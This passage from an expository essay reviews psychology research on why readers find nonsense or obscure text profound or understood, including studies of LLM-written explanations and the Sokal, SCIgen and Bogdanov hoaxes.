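Readers do not find everything profound, however. In the third study, 114 people gave mundane statements, such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music", an average profundity rating of only 1.4. They gave 2.7 to a mixture of random statements and Chopra's posts, and 3.1 to motivational sayings, such as one about a river that cuts through rock through persistence rather than power. The gap was wider in the fourth study, where random statements averaged 2.3 and motivational sayings 3.1.

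Swedish readers separated nonsense from genuine sayings more sharply. In *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* (Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018), 1,015 people rated how "meaningful and worth considering" fourteen sentences were, on a scale from 1 to 6. Average ratings ranged from 2.4 to 3.0 for the seven nonsense sentences and from 3.7 to 4.6 for the seven genuine sayings. Most people evidently notice some difference, even if they don't reject the nonsense outright.

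The instructions in the American and Canadian studies gave readers a reason to be charitable, because they described the statements as coming from "relevant websites" and asked people to think about what each one "might mean". Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may naturally assume that statements in a psychology study are meant to convey something. This fits Grice's principle, since the experimenter is also a speaker and participants had no reason to think the experimenter uncooperative.

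### What a name adds

If readers use the source to decide whom to blame when they can't follow a text, a respected name should matter most when the words themselves convey little. Gligorić and Vilotijević (2020), in *Who said it?*, tested this by presenting statements alone, with a famous author's name, or inside a short story. Participants in the first study rated statements in all three settings, while those in the second saw only one. A famous name made random statements seem more profound but had no consistent effect on meaningful quotations.

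A name also affects whether people look for meaning. *Hidden wisdom or pseudo-profound bullshit?* (Kara-Yakoubian et al., 2021) reports two experiments with 571 people. They searched more for meaning in random statements attributed to someone admired, such as the Dalai Lama, than in those attributed to someone less admired, such as Kim Kardashian. The supposed speaker made no such difference for mundane or motivational statements. People also judged the admired speakers' statements more profound and liked them better. The psychologists saw some good in this, because on certain measures people reasoned more wisely about nonsense from a speaker they admired.

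Scientists seem to benefit from this kind of trust almost everywhere. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. On a seven-point credibility scale, the scientist's statements scored 0.7 points higher on average, and they scored higher in every country. The researchers had not expected an overall difference. They had predicted that religious people would favour the guru and others the scientist, but greater religiosity only narrowed the scientist's lead.

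According to The Swaddle's *People find nonsense credible if they think a scientist said it*, 76 per cent of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's. These percentages overstate how many people were taken in, since someone with no opinion might well choose the midpoint. The study also had no anonymous source for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from trust in scientists and how much from distrust of gurus.

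### Equations, brain science and Dr. Fox

Technical material can impress readers even when it is unrelated to the rest of a text. Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics into social science, came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and scored the quality of each from 0 to 100.

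Half the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation, both adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the equation's symbols could stand for. Eriksson subtracted each participant's score for the unaltered abstract from their score for the altered one.

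| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the added equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

People with degrees in the humanities, social science and education gave higher ratings when the equation was included, but people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. The sixteen medical graduates were too few to show which group they resemble. The effect was at least as strong in people who had read more than 100 research reports as in those who had read between 10 and 100, so general experience of academic writing did not protect readers. Mathematical training is the obvious explanation for the difference between fields, but Eriksson did not test it, and people who choose different degrees also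 differ in other ways.

Deena Weisberg and her colleagues had found something similar with neuroscience in 2008. They gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the phenomenon. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the logic. For 81 people without relevant training, the neuroscience made the explanations more satisfying, especially the bad ones. It had a similar effect on 22 students in an introductory neuroscience course. The 48 experts did not find explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, and they rated the good ones lower when it was included.

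Later experiments have supported the main result and narrowed its interpretation. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues again found that superfluous neuroscience made explanations more appealing, but adding pictures of brains did not increase the effect. Robert Michael and colleagues had already found that such pictures had little or no effect in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor reported that irrelevant details from a more fundamental science made explanations more attractive in several fields, not only in psychology. Readers may therefore like explanations that seem to reach a deeper level, even if neuroscience doesn't especially impress them. The passages in these experiments were easy enough to read, so the results are better evidence of how readers respond to irrelevant details than of how they respond to text they cannot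 follow.

In the most famous demonstration, in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They coached him to use invented words, contradictions, non sequiturs and many jokes in a talk on game theory in medical education. Eleven mental health professionals and educators heard him in person, and 44 others in two groups watched a recording. Everyone in the live audience and large majorities of both recording groups said he had stimulated their thinking, and one person claimed to have read his publications.

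People can enjoy a lively lecture of nonsense without believing that they learned much from it. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad re-examined the 1973 result in 2014, using the original recording with several groups of students. The students again rated the lecture highly, but when asked directly about learning, which the 1973 questionnaire had not done, they did not report having learned much. A trained listener's favourable answer to "Did he stimulate your thinking?" may therefore be sincere without showing that the listener believed the lecture had taught them something.

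### When difficulty counts against the author

Obscurity does not always impress readers. Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in 2006 by taking application essays for graduate study in English literature and replacing many of the words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Stanford students were less inclined to admit applicants when they read the altered versions. Oppenheimer also compared two translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Readers judged the writer of the simpler one more intelligent, whether or not they knew it was Descartes.

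Easy reading can increase people's trust in a text, just as technical obscurity can. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews studies of this "easiness effect" in popular science. In several of them, non-experts found easier texts more credible than harder ones, felt more confident about judging the claims themselves, and felt less need to consult an expert.

These findings may fit together if the effect of difficulty depends on whether readers can tell that it is pointless. Readers who have struggled through a padded essay can usually see the simple thought underneath, and can judge the applicant worse for the long words. Readers without mathematical training can't tell whether an equation belongs in an abstract, but Eriksson's scientists presumably could, and they gave the abstract no credit for it.

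Readers may also forgive difficulty when they have another explanation for it. In another experiment, Oppenheimer gave some readers a copy printed with too little toner. They could see why it was hard to read and overcorrected for it, judging the author more intelligent than readers of a clear copy did. A scientific subject or an admired author might excuse difficulty in the same way. The Descartes result doesn't fit this idea well, since his name should have excused the harder translation, but perhaps the students could follow both translations well enough to prefer the clearer one.

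The experiments are also hard to compare. Oppenheimer asked about an author's intelligence and Eriksson about the quality of research. Eriksson's equation was a single opaque sentence at the end of an otherwise readable abstract, so it required little effort from the reader. A researcher could separate the explanations by giving people plain, padded and unintelligible versions of the same passage, each under both a famous name and an unknown one.

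### Is the assumption irrational?

Readers who assume that a specialist text makes sense are usually right, at least in fields where empty papers are rare. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber and colleagues (2010) give a simple reason for relying on other people: they are mistaken no more often than we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people, and they know things we don't.

Some of the experiments make this policy look foolish by giving readers false evidence. A scientist's name is a good reason to think that a sentence means something, and participants could not have known that the researchers had made up the connection. Even the higher ratings for abstracts with Eriksson's equation are partly defensible, because the added sentence was about further work, and a reader who trusted it could reasonably think that the paper contained more than the rest of the abstract described. That defence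 is weaker for people who had read a hundred reports, since they might have wondered why the rest of the abstract never mentioned the effects being modelled.

It is also unclear how far a rating of profundity expresses a belief. On Pennycook and colleagues' scale, four of the five possible answers rate a statement as at least somewhat profound. A polite participant who is unsure what to make of a sentence can easily choose "somewhat profound", and someone who likes its sound or, like Dalton, finds that it prompts a thought may choose a higher number. They can all give these ratings without believing that the sentence makes a claim.

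Some people seem to rate all statements generously. Pfattheicher and Schindler's *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio* (2016), a study of 196 Americans, found a correlation of 0.52 between ratings of random statements and ratings of ordinary ones. It called the ordinary statements mundane, but its example, "A wet person does not fear the rain," is one that Pennycook and colleagues had classed as a motivational saying. So the correlation may reflect a taste for sayings as much as a willingness to call anything profound. Politeness alone can't explain the results, because people were generous mainly to sentences that sounded as if they might be deep. In Pennycook and colleagues' third study, 80 per cent of the ratings for truly mundane statements were the lowest possible.

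Asking people to explain their reasoning should help show whether they are giving a text the benefit of the doubt or are convinced that it makes sense. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports on three studies in which people thought critically about their reasons and how they would explain them to others. This made them less receptive to pseudo-profound statements but had no effect on their response to scientific-sounding nonsense. One possible reason is that people expect to be able to explain a wise saying, so they notice when they can't. They don't expect to be able to explain science, so they learn nothing new when they fail, and they may not notice the failure at all if they wrongly feel they have understood.

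Whether it is reasonable to defer to a source depends largely on where its reputation came from. Someone who cannot follow a paper on semiconductor physics has evidence that physicists in the field know what they are talking about, because their theories help engineers build working phones. A guru's reputation may rest only on how readers have responded to the guru's texts. A newcomer who defers to the guru then relies on the judgement of earlier readers, many of whom may have deferred in the same way.

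## How well can readers tell whether they have understood?

Someone who takes a physicist's word about semiconductors usually knows that they haven't followed the physics. Other readers finish a text wrongly believing that they have followed it. *How sure am I?*, a study of comprehension in schoolchildren, notes that people who don't notice a gap in their understanding are less inclined to reread.

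Psychologists call readers' judgement of how well they have understood a text metacomprehension. Its accuracy matters here because an outsider's belief that they have followed a text is good evidence that the text says something only if outsiders seldom believe this about empty texts.

### Predictions against test scores

The standard experiment dates from the 1980s. People read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. The researchers correlate each reader's predictions with that reader's scores. The correlation is close to 1 for readers who can tell which texts they understood best, and averages 0 for readers who are guessing.

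In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, Wiley, George and Griffin (2025) analysed predictions from 188 students who had never taken a college course in geoscience. The students read six textbook excerpts of about 950 words each, on subjects such as cave formation and El Niño, and predicted how many of five questions they would get right on each. The questions required inference. For example, one asked in which weather anchovies, a cold-water fish, would do best off Peru and Ecuador. The El Niño excerpt doesn't mention anchovies, so students had to combine what they had read about upwelling, water temperature, air pressure and rain. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.19.

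Other experiments give similar results. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* puts the usual average at about 0.25 to 0.27. The average can be lower when the texts cover overlapping topics, as papers from a single field often do.

An invented reader shows what a figure of this size means.

| Text | Predicted score (out of 5) | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
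| Coal | 5 | 3 |
| Caves | 4 | 2 |
| Waves | 3 | 4 |
| Mountains | 2 | 3 |
| El Niño | 1 | 2 |

The gamma correlation, a common measure in this research, compares the texts two at a time. There are ten pairs, but coal and mountains have the same score, and so do caves and El Niño, which leaves eight. The reader ranked five of these correctly and three wrongly (coal above waves, caves above waves and caves above mountains). Gamma is the number right minus the number wrong, divided by the total, which here is (5 − 3) / 8, or 0.25. Tossing a coin would get four of the eight right on average. Wiley and colleagues used Pearson's correlation instead, which for these numbers is 0.19, the same as their students' average.

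Knowing which texts you understood best is a different skill from knowing how much you understood overall. The invented reader is only slightly overconfident overall, with a predicted average score of 3 and an actual average of 2.8. The geoscience students were poor at both skills. They expected to get about 51 per cent of the questions right and got about 38 per cent, where guessing would have got about 25. Five people who answered the questions with the texts in front of them averaged 92 per cent, so the excerpts don't explain the students' low scores.

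Part of the low correlation comes from the tests. With only five questions on each text, luck affects the scores, and even a reader with perfect self-knowledge can't predict luck. But if that were the main problem, changing how people read would hardly raise the correlation, and some ways of reading raise it a great deal.

People seem much better at judging whether they know a subject than whether they have understood a particular text. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between knowledge workers' ratings of their own machine learning knowledge and their test scores. The correlation measures how closely the ratings tracked differences between people, which are easy to judge if some people know far more than others. So most outsiders to cryptography probably know they are outsiders, even if they can't tell whether they have understood a particular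 cryptography paper.

A little familiarity with a topic may even make comprehension worse. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries generated by an LLM, and those who called the topics more familiar tended to score lower on comprehension. This evidence is weak, because the statistical model behind it was not significant as a whole.

### What readers judge by

We can't inspect our own understanding directly, so we infer it from signs such as how much we remember. The psychologist Walter Kintsch's theory of reading helps explain why memory can mislead us. Readers retain some of the wording and work out what each sentence states. If all goes well, they also build a mental model of the situation the text describes. They need that model to answer questions that the text doesn't answer directly, like the one about anchovies.

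In 1903 Andrew Ingraham made up the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes." Any English speaker can say what distims the doshes (the gostak) and what the gostak does to them (it distims them). You could memorise a page about gostaks, answer simple questions on it and still have no idea what it was about. An empty paper can give readers as many grammatical sentences to repeat as a good one, so readers who judge their understanding by what they can repeat may well feel that they have understood it.

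Many readers judge their understanding by what they can repeat. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, in *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, found that when readers didn't know what kind of test to expect, their predictions tracked their memory for the texts better than their ability to draw inferences. Wiley and colleagues asked the geoscience students what they had considered when making their predictions. About 45 per cent mentioned memory, interest, familiarity or superficial features such as length, and their average correlation was 0.11. The others mentioned cues such as being able to explain or connect the ideas, and their average correlation was 0.25.

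Readers also judge their understanding by fluency, or how easily a text reads. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that learners who feel they are making more effort are less confident that they have learned. Lower confidence does go with lower scores, so effort is of some use as a clue, but its connection with scores is only indirect. Someone working hard at a difficult proof, for example, may be learning a lot.

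Fluency also affects what people believe. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people gave higher truth ratings to plausible statements they had already met in earlier sessions. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to call the easier ones to read true. These were short factual claims that most participants couldn't check from memory.

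Readers can reasonably treat ease of reading as a sign that they have understood when it comes from knowing the subject, but it misleads them when it comes from something else, such as repetition, good typography or a competent editor.

### Contradictions that readers miss

The standard experiments use only texts that make sense, so a low correlation doesn't show how often people think they have understood a text that makes no sense. Experiments that plant defects in a text come closer to measuring this. In a 1977 study, Ellen Markman asked young children to help her improve the instructions for a card game. The instructions told players to see who had the "special card", but never explained what made a card special. Third-graders soon noticed the omission, but many first-graders didn't notice it until they tried to play.

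Two years later, Markman read short, self-contradictory essays to older children. According to one, there is no light at the bottom of the ocean, fish need light to see, and some fish there find food by its colour. Even twelve-year-olds thought many of these essays made sense.

Adults miss contradictions too. Arthur Glenberg, Alex Wilkinson and William Epstein (1982) told readers to look for contradictions in passages that each contained one. They counted an "illusion of knowing" whenever a reader missed the contradiction but reported high comprehension. This happened often, even when the two conflicting sentences were next to each other.

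José Otero and Walter Kintsch (1992) gave Spanish secondary-school students a passage on superconductivity that first said people had achieved it only by cooling materials close to absolute zero, and later said they had achieved it by heating them. Many students did not notice the contradiction. When they recalled the passage, some left out one of the claims and others added something that reconciled the two.

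The students who reconciled the claims were doing what Grice thought listeners do, looking for an interpretation under which the speaker makes sense. Some of them may have rated their comprehension highly because they understood their own repaired version. Repairing a text this way is sensible when the problem is a misprint, but it can leave a reader with a clear idea that the author never had. A reader who misses one contradiction may still have understood everything else, so these experiments don't show that people will accept a whole paper with nothing in it.

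Readers may do little checking even of a single sentence. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981) asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most answered "two", although they knew that it was Noah who had the ark. People did notice the error when the question named Nixon instead. They seem to check that a word roughly fits the context, and Moses, another Old Testament figure with a story about water, fits well enough. An outsider can check nearly all the terms in a technical paper only in this rough way. "Gauge symmetry" sounds as if it belongs in a paper full of mathematics, and the outsider doesn't know enough to catch a wrong use of it.

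The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues call this kind of reading "good enough" processing. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib," many people say that Anna dressed the baby, although grammatically she dressed herself. Peter Wason and Shuli Reich (1979) studied a harder case, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Nearly everyone takes this to mean that we should treat every head injury, however small. But "No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban every missile, however small, so by the same grammar the head injury sentence means that we should ignore every head injury. People read it as good advice because they already know that head injuries should be treated.

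### How a zip works

People can wrongly believe for years that they understand something if nobody asks them to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices worked, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Many discovered that they knew what a zip does and what it looks like, but not what makes the teeth lock together. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

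The drop was much smaller or absent when Rozenblit and Keil asked about capital cities, the plots of films or how to do things such as bake biscuits, which suggests that a hard task does not simply make people more modest about everything. People seem to know whether they can name the capital of Brazil, probably because they can try it in a second. An explanation has no obvious end. You can always say something about how a lock works, but it is hard to know in advance how much detail you can give.

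*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a finding by Michael Chromik and colleagues that people who had read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

Readers of a technical paper seldom have to explain or predict anything. Trying to explain may also help less with science than with an object like a zip. In Kara-Yakoubian's studies, it didn't make people less receptive to scientific-sounding nonsense.

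### Clarity as a reason to stop

The easiness effect mentioned earlier suggests that simplifying a text can make readers surer of themselves than they should be. In earlier studies, researchers wrote the texts themselves, but Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017) found the effect with real articles too. Laypeople agreed more with articles written for the public than with those written for experts, and were more confident in their own judgments about the claims.

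The laypeople may have been right to agree, since many popular articles are accurate, but their extra confidence in their own verdicts is harder to defend. A popular article is easy to read partly because the writer has left out the measurement problems and competing studies that a reader would need to judge the claim independently. Someone who reads that a supplement strengthens bones may understand every word and still be unable to tell whether it does.

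The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021) why this feeling might be dangerous. We don't have time to investigate everything, so we need a signal for when to stop. Nguyen thinks we use the feeling of clarity as that signal. When something feels clear, we conclude that we have thought about it enough and move on. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get us to stop before we find the flaws in what they have told us.

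Nguyen argues that a manipulator who wanted to fake the feeling of understanding would imitate what real understanding does for us. When we understand a subject, we can classify new cases quickly, see connections, produce explanations and tell other people about it. A conspiracy theory offers all of this, because its believers can explain any news story within seconds. Nguyen's other example is the bureaucratic score, such as a university ranking, which makes a messy comparison feel settled. A manipulator also has an advantage over an honest writer, who has to describe reality accurately even though it is often untidy.

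Nguyen accepts that we could hardly do without the feeling of clarity as a signal. It often comes from understanding, and people who never trusted it would never finish thinking about anything. But Nguyen argues that it becomes unreliable when someone has a reason to make us feel it and can do so without helping us understand anything.

Even a writer who wants only to please readers, not manipulate them, will tend to produce whatever feels clear to them. Developers train LLMs partly on people's preferences between answers, so LLMs could also come to produce text that feels clear, even if nobody intends to deceive.

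Nguyen's argument that readers take ease as a sign that there is nothing left to check complements Sperber's account of gurus, whose admirers take difficulty as a sign of depth. A text could benefit from both effects if it had a clear introduction that left readers feeling they had the main idea, followed by opaque technical passages.

### Explanations written by a machine

LLMs can explain almost anything in plain, well-organised sentences. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested LLM-written explanations of seven kinds of diagram that show how an AI model reached its output. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26 points. The gain in trust came through the gain in felt understanding, so it matters how closely felt understanding matches actual understanding.

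In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how explanations affect readers' confidence in an answer. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to trivia questions and to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. In one experiment, they varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

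Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference too small to mean much. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which readers never saw, distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, at about 75 to 78 per cent.

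Most readers knew too little to judge the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the LLM's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the LLM was right in 39 per cent of the same cases. Readers responded sensibly when an answer began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues calculated that if such phrases had matched the LLM's internal confidence, readers would have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

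The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so about half of the multiple-choice answers were wrong. A reader who trusts a current model on the same questions would be wrong less often, but length would be no better a guide to accuracy. The experiment measured whether people believed an answer, not whether they thought they understood it.

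In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared how well people felt they understood with how well they did when tested. Each of 85 people at European universities used one of four versions of an LLM assistant to clarify an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People with the standard chatbot reported high understanding but learned the least, while those whose version gave guided hints learned the most. Felt and actual understanding matched best in a version that used "future-self explanations", which draw on research into self-explanation, but people found that version more demanding. Because each version had only a fraction of the 85 people, the exact ranking of the versions is less certain than the mismatch in the chatbot group.

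LLMs don't always make people overconfident. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who had no LLM, unrestricted use of one, or guided use, and then tested all of them without help. On one topic, the students without an LLM overestimated their scores by about 17 points, the unrestricted group underestimated theirs by about 14, and the guided group was off by only 1. The groups didn't differ reliably on two other topics. Perhaps the students who used an LLM rated themselves lower because they knew they had relied on it for weeks. Someone who has just read one smooth explanation wouldn't have that reason to doubt their understanding.

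Interviews give a better idea of how it feels to make this mistake. *Cognitive offloading and metacognitive calibration in generative AI-mediated doctoral learning* (Gao and Zhang, 2026) analyses interviews with 28 doctoral students at six Chinese universities. A philosophy student had read a paragraph from an LLM that was so fluent that the concept seemed clear. Later, the student could not rebuild the argument in other words: "I could only repeat the AI's wording". This is the gostak problem again, except that the paragraph may have been meaningful.

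A management student asked an LLM for a theoretical framework and received a set of variables, links and hypotheses that looked complete. When her supervisor asked why the variables should be connected, she couldn't say. Another student's LLM produced a tidy thesis outline that hid the gaps between chapters. The student realised that some of its transitions "were just nice headings". Both students had something that looked like an argument before they had worked out the reasoning, and an outside reader of the finished thesis might not have been able to tell.

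Maier (2026), in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, offers an explanation that fits these cases. The quality of someone's work is usually a fair clue to their competence, and people still use it to judge their own competence when an LLM did much of the work. The review is conceptual and reports no new data.

The interviews can't show how common the problem is. Gao and Zhang sought out some students who had been unsure about AI output, and had no comparison group of students working without LLMs. The method also misses the most serious cases, because students can describe an illusion of understanding only after they have recognized it.

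### What makes readers more accurate

Asking themselves whether they have understood usually doesn't help readers learn more. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that students who rated their understanding usually learned no more than students who just read. Students learned much more when they had to recall the material before rating it, but readers apparently don't do this unless told to.

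Recalling a text also makes readers' ratings of their understanding more accurate, especially after a delay. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites an experiment in which adults listed keywords for each text some time after reading it, then judged how well they had understood it. The average correlation between judgements and test scores rose from 0.27 to about 0.70. In terms of the worked example, that is a rise from about 64 to 85 correctly ranked pairs of texts in a hundred. Sixth-graders reached about 0.40, whereas children without help often score zero or below.

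The delay matters because the wording of a text fades faster than a mental model of its subject. If you summarise a page as soon as you have read it, you can work largely from memory of the sentences, but an hour later you have to rely on whatever you understood. Waiting alone, or reading someone else's list of keywords, doesn't have the same effect.

The improvement looks smaller when 26 comparisons of such methods with ordinary reading are pooled. The average correlation between readers' judgments of their understanding and their test scores was 0.14 without the methods and 0.41 with them, an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations. Delayed summaries had a medium-sized effect. Telling readers to expect questions that require inference, and giving them some examples, had the largest effect, but it doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. Wiley and colleagues gave all their geoscience students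 those instructions, and the average correlation was still only 0.19.

One of the doctoral students in Gao and Zhang's study used self-explanation to check explanations from an LLM. She closed the page and tried to explain the theory herself, and if she couldn't, she went back to the original text. The evidence for self-explanation is mixed. The pooled comparisons included only two studies of it by itself, and one found a clear benefit while the other found none. Results have been better when people explained a text on a second reading, and this may be because explaining it during the first is too much to do at once.

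Sketching can also help. Wiley and colleagues told half of their students to draw the processes described in each excerpt, with boxes and arrows if they liked. Sketching accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy that the rest of the design left unexplained. Their statistics imply that the average correlation was about 0.16 higher for the students who sketched. Earlier experiments in which students drew concept maps or diagrams found larger effects, between 0.75 and 1.32 standard deviations, perhaps because those students had more guidance.

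Students who didn't sketch judged their understanding least accurately when only some of the excerpts had illustrations. Each picture probably misled different readers in different ways, since students didn't simply rate the illustrated texts higher. Sketching removed this disadvantage, even though only 30 per cent of the sketches showed a causal idea or a relationship. The rest showed only objects, such as a rock. Students did better on the test when their sketches showed how the process worked.

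These methods improve readers' judgement of their understanding more than the understanding itself. Across the same pooled comparisons, test scores rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. An outsider who puts a difficult paper aside and tries to summarise it an hour later will mostly learn how little they understood, and will still have to work out whether the writing is the cause.

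## Do experts recognise empty text in their own field?

A reader who can't tell whether a text is empty or they know too little to understand it can ask an expert in the field. The earlier worked example used invented figures for how often experts judge this correctly, and the real figures are hard to measure. Researchers would have to give experts both empty and genuine papers from their own speciality, make sure the experts read them, and count how often they accept an empty paper or reject a genuine one. Most of the evidence comes from hoaxes and disputes, which usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

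### Feeling like an expert

How expert people think they are can be a poor guide to whether they will spot nonsense. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then to say how well they knew 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and the psychologists had made up the other three ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). People who rated their knowledge of finance more highly claimed to know more about the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

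People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about invented biological terms in particular. They did so even when warned. The psychologists told 49 people that some of the terms would be fictitious, and those who felt expert still claimed more knowledge of "meta-toxins" than the others did. In a final experiment, people who felt good at geography after taking an easy quiz were more likely to say they knew of places that don't exist.

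Real expertise helps. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, reported that true experts overclaim less and self-perceived experts overclaim more. Expertise gave the most protection to people who also thought of themselves as experts. The people most likely to overclaim are therefore probably those with high confidence and little knowledge. This matters for peer review, because conferences such as ICLR ask reviewers to rate their own confidence.

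As mentioned earlier, knowledge workers' ratings of their machine learning knowledge tracked their test scores well, but someone can be right that they know more than their colleagues and still assume too quickly that they know a particular term. It is also easy to claim some familiarity with "annualized credit", which consists of two ordinary financial words and has a meaning one could guess. Someone who does so might still reject ten pages of made-up finance.

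### What the famous hoaxes tested

In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article by the physicist Alan Sokal about the supposed political lessons of quantum gravity. He soon revealed that it was a parody, filled with errors about physics and mathematics along with real quotations from admired theorists. The editors had found the article odd and asked him to cut much of the philosophy and many of the footnotes. He refused, and they printed it anyway, without asking a physicist to read it.

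The editors were outsiders to physics, so the hoax shows little about whether experts recognise empty text. It shows how some outsiders treated an article they couldn't judge, by an author who had the right credentials and seemed to be on their side. The article also wasn't entirely empty. Sokal suggested, for example, that the value of pi depends on history, which is false but clear enough for any mathematician to reject. He later conceded that the publication proved little beyond the carelessness of one journal's editors.

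With SCIgen there is no doubt that the text is empty. Three students at MIT wrote this program in 2005 to generate computer science papers, complete with graphs and references. It uses a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing a placeholder with words or with further placeholders. A very small one might have this rule:

SENTENCE → "We" VERB "that" THING "and" THING "are" RELATION

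If the program has 3 verbs, 20 things and 5 relations, this rule alone yields 3 × 20 × 20 × 5 = 6,000 sentences, such as "We confirm that web browsers and red-black trees are incompatible." The grammar is called context-free because each replacement does not depend on the words around it. The program can therefore produce a sentence stating one result and then a sentence discussing an unrelated one, and nothing in the program represents what the paper is about.

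A computer scientist who read a page of this would very likely notice that it was empty. One of the students' first papers credited congestion control, a way of managing network traffic, with making "the evaluation of web browsers" possible. A conference accepted that paper as "non-reviewed", and its organisers explained that no reviewers' reports had arrived in time. The conference rejected another SCIgen paper from the same students.

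Other people later used SCIgen to pad their publication records and collect citations. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé found 243 published papers containing SCIgen text, from 19 publishers. They estimated that such papers made up 75 of every million papers in the information and computing sciences. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of them and silently removed 34, but were still distributing the other 197 without warning. Probably nobody read these papers before they were published, because it is hard to believe that competent reviewers read many of them and thought they made sense.

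The case of Igor and Grichka Bogdanov is more troubling because specialists did read their work. The twins, well known in France as television presenters, received doctorates from the University of Burgundy, Grichka in mathematics in 1999 and Igor in physics in 2002. They also published papers about the beginning of the universe in physics journals. In autumn 2002 a rumour spread by email that their work was a hoax on physics, like Sokal's on cultural studies. The brothers always insisted that they were serious.

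Physicists disagreed about the work. Roman Jackiw of MIT, who had examined Igor's thesis, said it showed some originality and some familiarity with the jargon. The mathematical physicist John Baez thought the brothers had put the right buzzwords in roughly the right order without any logic to connect them. *Classical and Quantum Gravity* had published one of the papers on its referees' advice, but its editors later said the paper didn't meet the journal's standards. The brothers also claimed that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings always lines up with the initial singularity, the starting point of the universe. A physicist might call this false, or might say a pendulum can't line up with such a thing.

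The Bogdanov affair shows that qualified people can read the same text and disagree about whether it says anything. It doesn't show how often they are right, because there was no confession to check their answers against. Unlike Sokal and the SCIgen students, who revealed their hoaxes, the Bogdanovs maintained that they had meant every word.

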